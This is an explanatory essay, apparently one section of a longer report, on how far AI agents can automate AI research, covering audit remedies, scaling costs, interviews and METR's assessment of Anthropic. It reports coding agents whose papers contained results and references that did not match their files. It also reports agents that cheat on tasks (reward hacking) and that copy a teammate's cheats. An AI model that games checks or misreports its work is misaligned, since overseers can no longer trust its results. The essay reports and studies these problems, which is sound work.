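In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning and colleagues collected 3,048 attempts to implement fixed ideas on 31 tasks, all of which involved classifying rows in a table of data. Their follow-up experiment used 18 of the tasks:

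1. For each of four ideas, a language model wrote five programs.
2. The researchers picked the idea with the best average score and kept its highest-scoring program.
3. The model wrote 12 fresh programs for each idea, without seeing the earlier ones.
4. The researchers compared the kept program with the fresh ones on data that had played no part in the choice.

They did this with a tightly limited coding session and a more open-ended one. The table gives the average gain over a standard program, in percentage points of accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference.

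| | Limited session | Open-ended session |
|---|---|---|
| Kept program | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Difference | 0.38 (0.08 to 0.82) | 0.45 (0.05 to 1.12) |

In the limited sessions, about four fifths of the winner's gain belonged to the program and only one fifth to the idea.

However, the team had planned this only as a secondary comparison. The four primary tests checked whether using more programs per idea, or average scores instead of best scores, led to better choices of idea. None showed a clear effect (every adjusted p-value was at least 0.56). The difference in the table also depends on a few tasks. On the median task it was only 0.03 points in the limited sessions and 0.02 in the open-ended ones. Fresh programs that crashed counted as a 10% loss, which lowered the average for fresh programs. When the researchers included only complete programs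 that followed the idea faithfully, the open-ended difference was 0.33 points, and it fell to 0.01 without one task. So a winning program's score can greatly overstate the value of its idea, but on most of these tasks it did not.

Programs that did well on one part of the data also tended to do well on another, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68, so the better programs were not merely lucky. It therefore makes sense to reuse a winning program as it stands. Before recommending the idea behind it for a larger model with different code, a researcher should have the idea implemented again, preferably several times. Most of the transformer changes that Narang and colleagues tested in a new codebase did not help, perhaps partly because the original gains depended on how the changes were implemented.

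More seeds would not have exposed the difference, because 69% to 83% of the complete programs had identical accuracy on all three seeds. In this study, writing another program was a better use of time than rerunning an old one. This may not hold for large language models, which take far longer to train than to code.

### Papers written by agents

When an agent also writes up its work, readers have to trust its description of the experiments. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics. For each paper, an agent chose the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the text, at an average cost of about $9. The researchers then compared every paper with the code and logs behind it.

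| Share of papers with the problem | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or methods that don't match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Fabricated or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Too few experiments for the claim | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Codex was the most honest, partly because it attempted less. It often presented its work as a pilot study that used one small dataset or one seed. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on them.

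An automated reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference (5.42). But its scores were a poor measure of quality, since it rated accepted human papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.52 points in human reviewers' scores. When AI reviewers could also inspect the files, each agent's scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Zhang and colleagues thought none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

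When Codex repeated its GPU topics on faster chips, its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26, so the weakness lay in planning and carrying out the experiments rather than in the hardware. These agents are several model generations old, and newer ones may invent fewer results. The audit also shows an advantage of digital research. Because the agents had left complete records, the reviewers could check a reported number against the file it came from.

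### Higher scores without the work

An agent can also raise its score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The security start-up Gray Swan tests for this in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the results for 20 models. The table combines the tracker's figure for Gemini 4 Neon with the figures in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

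| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test repeats each version of a scenario five times. With so few runs, the small differences near the top mean less than the huge gap between top and bottom. Gray Swan also counts agents that cross a boundary they should respect, which would not always spoil a research result.

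Even a low rate of cheating matters in a long search. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of its experiments, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 experiments would be 55%. At 4.1%, it would be 98%. A loop that keeps whatever improves the score would then probably select the cheat, since cheating can raise a score more than honest work does. Real research may tempt agents less often than Gray Swan's scenarios do. For example, the hourly checks in Prime Intellect's August speedrun trials found no cheating.

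Agents that share their results can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents that rarely cheated alone and saw a teammate's cheat pass the check, 94% then cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. A team that shares an experiment log should therefore probably delete rejected cheats from it.

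Vaid's agents cheated much more than Gray Swan's best models. Even with an empty log, 33% cheated when told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. The wording of the instructions and the choice of models may each explain part of the difference.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to retrain the winner with new seeds. In the example of 100 useless changes, eight new runs of the winner and eight of the original recipe take 80 minutes on one GPU, and the apparent gain of 0.005 will shrink to about zero, give or take 0.001. Jain and Linares built this step into an agent that designs spacecraft controllers. The agent's search can be optimistic, and a separate audit then retrains its best result with new seeds and removes its edits one at a time to see which matter. For a program with 20 edits and eight seeds, the removals would take 160 runs, or about 13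 hours at five minutes each.

Correcting for many comparisons takes more compute. Detecting a true gain of 0.001 takes 63 runs of each recipe by the earlier sample-size formula, and about 150 if the researcher divides the 5% chance of a false alarm among 100 tests. One GPU would need 53 days to test all 100 changes this way. Running every change once and then testing only the best five on fresh seeds takes a little over two days. This plan also prevents false claims, but it misses most small improvements, because a change that truly helps by 0.001 has only about a one in eight chance of reaching the top five.

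An audit can also require an agent's result to beat what luck alone would produce. Gençay used K(N) for this in searches for stock-trading strategies. Agents reported a strategy in all 16 searches without the rule, but reported finding nothing in 36 of the 37 with it. The strict rule was probably right, because no version of the search did clearly better than zero on data it had not used. Machine learning has many real improvements left to find, so a rule this strict could reject good work there. The threshold also depends on how widely the candidates' scores vary, so an agent can lower it through its choice of candidates. Gençay recommends setting a minimum in advance or never letting the threshold fall.

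A sealed test set, which the agent can't see or query during the search, guards against results that scored well on the validation set by luck. It must be used rarely, because every published result gives the next search some information about it. He et al. go further and argue that the score that guides a search should never also certify its result. They compare research to fuzz testing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to find bugs. The tester uses the amount of code each input reaches to choose the next inputs, but reports a bug only when a separate check detects a failure. Separating the two in research requires someone to build and protect a second evaluation.

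A certificate can also cover where a result came from. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first confirm that an agent's result is a real improvement. They then give similar agents the same starting information and web pages, but not the original agent's experiments. If these agents still reach the result, the experiments weren't needed to find it. In a trial on real data, none of 96 attempts reached the result, so the success rate is probably below 4.7%. The method requires many extra agent runs, and it can't show that a result is important.

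Few research agents have such safeguards. In *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) judged that 17 of 21 systems used a single score to decide what to keep and that 15 relied on their own evaluators to validate results. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of 24 systems had released code, but only nine had released the seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

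### Are the remedies cheaper than in a laboratory?

Laboratories face the best-of-many problem too. If all 36,000 mixtures that OpenAI and Ginkgo tested had been equally good, the best measured result would still have been about four standard deviations above average. Repeating a winning experiment in a laboratory takes more ingredients and robot time, and A-Lab would need hours in the furnace for each batch of repeats. Retraining a small model with new seeds takes far fewer resources. Software can also record every attempt, including failures, so an auditor knows how many results the winner was chosen from.

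The advantage is smaller for validation data. A chemist who repeats a synthesis gets a new sample and a new measurement, but a new training run is scored on the same validation text unless someone replaces it. New text for measuring loss costs almost nothing, but people have to write and check new test questions. Repeating runs with new seeds is cheap only for small models. At nanochat's $73 a run, the 16 runs in the example above would cost about $1,170.

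## Reports from researchers and AI companies: what holds at full scale

AI companies rarely publish what their largest training runs cost, so a current figure has to start from an outside estimate. One such estimate, based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips, is that training Claude Mythos took about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. In a large, well-organised run, an H100 chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the time needed is

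**10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 690 million GPU-hours**

This would cost $2.1 billion at the $3.04 per GPU-hour that Karpathy paid for nanochat. The run would take more than nine months on 100,000 H100s. Newer chips are more than twice as fast and large customers pay less per hour, so the real run probably took less time and money, perhaps a few months and several hundred million dollars. The table also includes Meta's largest Llama 3 model, for which Meta published the GPU-hours.

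| Training run | H100 hours | Cost at nanochat's price | Cost of eight seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, matching GPT-2 (January 2026) | 24 | $73 | $584 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights (2024) | 31 million | $94 million | $750 million |
| A run of 10²⁷ operations | 690 million | $2.1 billion | $17 billion |

In the earlier example, confirming a gain of 0.001 bits per byte took 126 five-minute runs. At the size in the last row, 126 runs would cost about $265 billion.

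A company that has enough compute to train a model twice with different seeds can lower the loss more by training one model for longer. Suppose a model's loss is 0.5 nats above the lowest possible value, and ten times as much compute would cut that gap by 20%. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by about 0.03 nats. Training two models with different seeds and keeping the better one lowers it by only about 0.005 nats on average, if seed noise is as large as in the models with 300 million weights described earlier. So companies train the model once, for longer, and don't learn how much its scores depended on the seed.

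A full-scale model's program and checkpoints are as easy to copy as a small model's, but running them is expensive. Even when a run is forked from a late checkpoint to avoid repeating earlier training, one extra continuation of the last tenth of a $2.1 billion run costs $210 million.

### Judging a large run by small ones

Companies can't compare recipes at full size, so they compare them in small models and extend the trend. This goes wrong when one recipe starts ahead but improves more slowly. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap between a recipe's loss and the lowest possible loss to 80% of its size for recipe A and 82% for recipe B.

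| Compute, relative to the first test | Gap for A (nats) | Gap for B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.779 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.512 | 0.524 |
| 10,000 | 0.410 | 0.430 |

Recipe B does clearly better on the first two tests and ties the third, but it is the wrong choice for the full run. A researcher who fits a line to each recipe's results could predict that B will fall behind, but only if seed noise is small enough for them to tell 80% from 82%.

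Meta found that annealing on mathematics practice problems helped the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model but not the 405-billion-weight one. It attributed this to the larger model already being able to reason well enough without the practice. If so, repeating the small-model experiment with more random seeds would only have made the researchers more confident in a result that didn't carry over to full scale.

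The opposite mistake is to discard a method that works only in large models. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), one researcher gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. An agent that screens every idea in five-minute runs would discard such a method and have no reason to retest it.

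### What researchers said in interviews

All eight of Owen's interviewees expected engineering work, such as implementing and debugging experiments, to drive the automation of AI research over the following five years, but they disagreed about how soon it would happen. Two thought agents would carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions. Two expected only modest help, and one of the eight called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic limit. The other four fell in between.

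Owen also showed them sample tasks, such as replacing a model's attention mechanism with a more efficient one and measuring the effect. One researcher, who had spent at least a month on work like this, thought an AI that could do it would take over 60% of the job. Another thought it would save hours or days in a months-long project. Six of the eight doubted that AI would reach this level soon. Two years later, agents change architectures and test the results themselves, as in Karpathy's nanochat trials, so most of the group was too cautious about timing.

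Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a more extreme case, in which compute kept growing at its usual rate but every employee had 30 AI copies who each thought 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much labour. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. Most said the main limit would be how long experiments take to run, and one said experiments were already queuing for chips.

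The researchers were less sure how much more they could learn from the same chips. Their suggestions included catching subtle mistakes, stopping hopeless experiments early and watching every run constantly. They defined mistakes broadly, to include running an experiment and then realising that it addressed the wrong question. One researcher thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing experiments better could help a great deal. Another thought that people already choose well and that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. *TasteVal* gives some support to the first view, since Claude Opus 5.5 matched human experts using less than half as much compute, but the tasks in *TasteVal* were small.

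The researchers expected abundant AI labour to help most with small experiments, because writing the code accounts for most of their cost. Large runs would benefit less, because teams try them at a smaller size first and so have fewer bugs left to remove.

Forethought found its five interviewees through its own professional contacts and considers them typical of people who expect fast progress. They gave their answers in March 2024, before anyone could observe research agents doing this work. With samples this small, the reasons interviewees gave are more useful than their numerical answers.

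### A list of research tasks

Instead of asking how much of AI research is automated, one can ask about each task separately. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories. The category for running systems, for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping clusters of chips healthy and keeping public models available. The list is modeled on O\*NET, a database of American jobs, whose entry for computer scientists is too vague to help.

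Epoch's staff rated each task by how far they thought current models automate it:

| Rating | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasionally helps, for example with looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, under supervision |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

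Epoch acknowledges that such ratings are subjective, and an average of them would hide bottlenecks. If AI fully automated nine of ten equally long tasks and could not help with the tenth, the average would be 4.5, but the work could go at most ten times as fast. The tenth task might well be one that needs judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. Epoch split such tasks more finely because people disagree about how soon AI will do them.

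### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on data that outsiders don't normally see. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data also included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

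The main published measurement of acceleration uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's central estimate is that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

| Estimate | Pace relative to before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
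| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Including unreleased models also affects the result. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

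METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, or about 0.7 of the rise from 1 to 1.9, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

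### From a doubled pace to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using 2 to 3.
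2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in algorithms is the square root of the speedup in labour, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour over time, perhaps 10 times as much by now.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, and Cotra finds the agreement striking. The agreement depends heavily on the second step, though. If labour mattered less, with the speedup in algorithms equal to labour to the power 0.3 instead of 0.5, researchers would have to work 10 to 39 times as fast even before the third step.

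Forethought's interviews give some reason to think that labour does count for less. With 900 times the labour, Cotra's first two steps imply that algorithms would improve 30 times as fast and overall progress would be roughly 15 to 20 times as fast as normal, which is at the very top of the range the five researchers gave. But the researchers were guessing about a situation nobody had seen, and their estimates covered years of progress, during which good ideas would become scarcer.

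The calculation also shows how progress can speed up even when nobody can afford to repeat the largest runs. If METR is right about training compute, the extra progress came mostly from using the chips better. Researchers do much of that work in experiments far smaller than the final run.

### Whether crisp targets come first

METR's estimate describes how much Claude has improved at "well-specified tasks", not which parts of Anthropic's research Claude has taken over. It seems to fit the view that AI will first automate research with crisp targets, but a benchmark of well-specified tasks would show improvement only on those tasks even if AI had sped up every kind of research equally.

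The limit may also reflect what benchmarks can measure. Most use self-contained tasks that are easy to check, as Understanding AI points out. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, likewise doubts that the findings apply equally to more complex work. The index would look the same whether Anthropic's models were improving just as fast at messier work or hardly at all.

Better evidence for the view comes from what AI does inside the companies. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a July 2025 workshop with staff from leading AI companies and outside experts, reports that AI appeared to help most with engineering, especially coding. Both findings are what we would expect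 if crisp tasks came first. A direct test would compare the speedup in, say, writing kernels with the speedup in choosing what to train, but METR's public assessment gives no figures for separate stages.

### How far to trust companies' accounts

People who describe their own speedup tend to think of the tasks where AI helped most. One successful researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would otherwise take hours. The whole job speeds up less because it also includes tasks where AI helps less.

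METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the small sample and to the questions' wording and lack of detail, and noted that people find it hard to make such estimates accurately. Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down.

Companies also have a stake in the answer. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a threshold applies once the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, if AI is a plausible cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company considered a higher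 figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

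Outside evaluators have interests too. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work.

More data might not settle the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that experts who expect rapid automation and those who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so both groups can often fit a new result into their view. Toner and colleagues still want companies to publish more, because almost all the evidence now comes from what companies choose to release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing how much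 of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. The company plans to let outside evaluators verify these figures. METR had meant to check the division of compute between capabilities and safety during its eleven weeks, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR had reached a conclusion.
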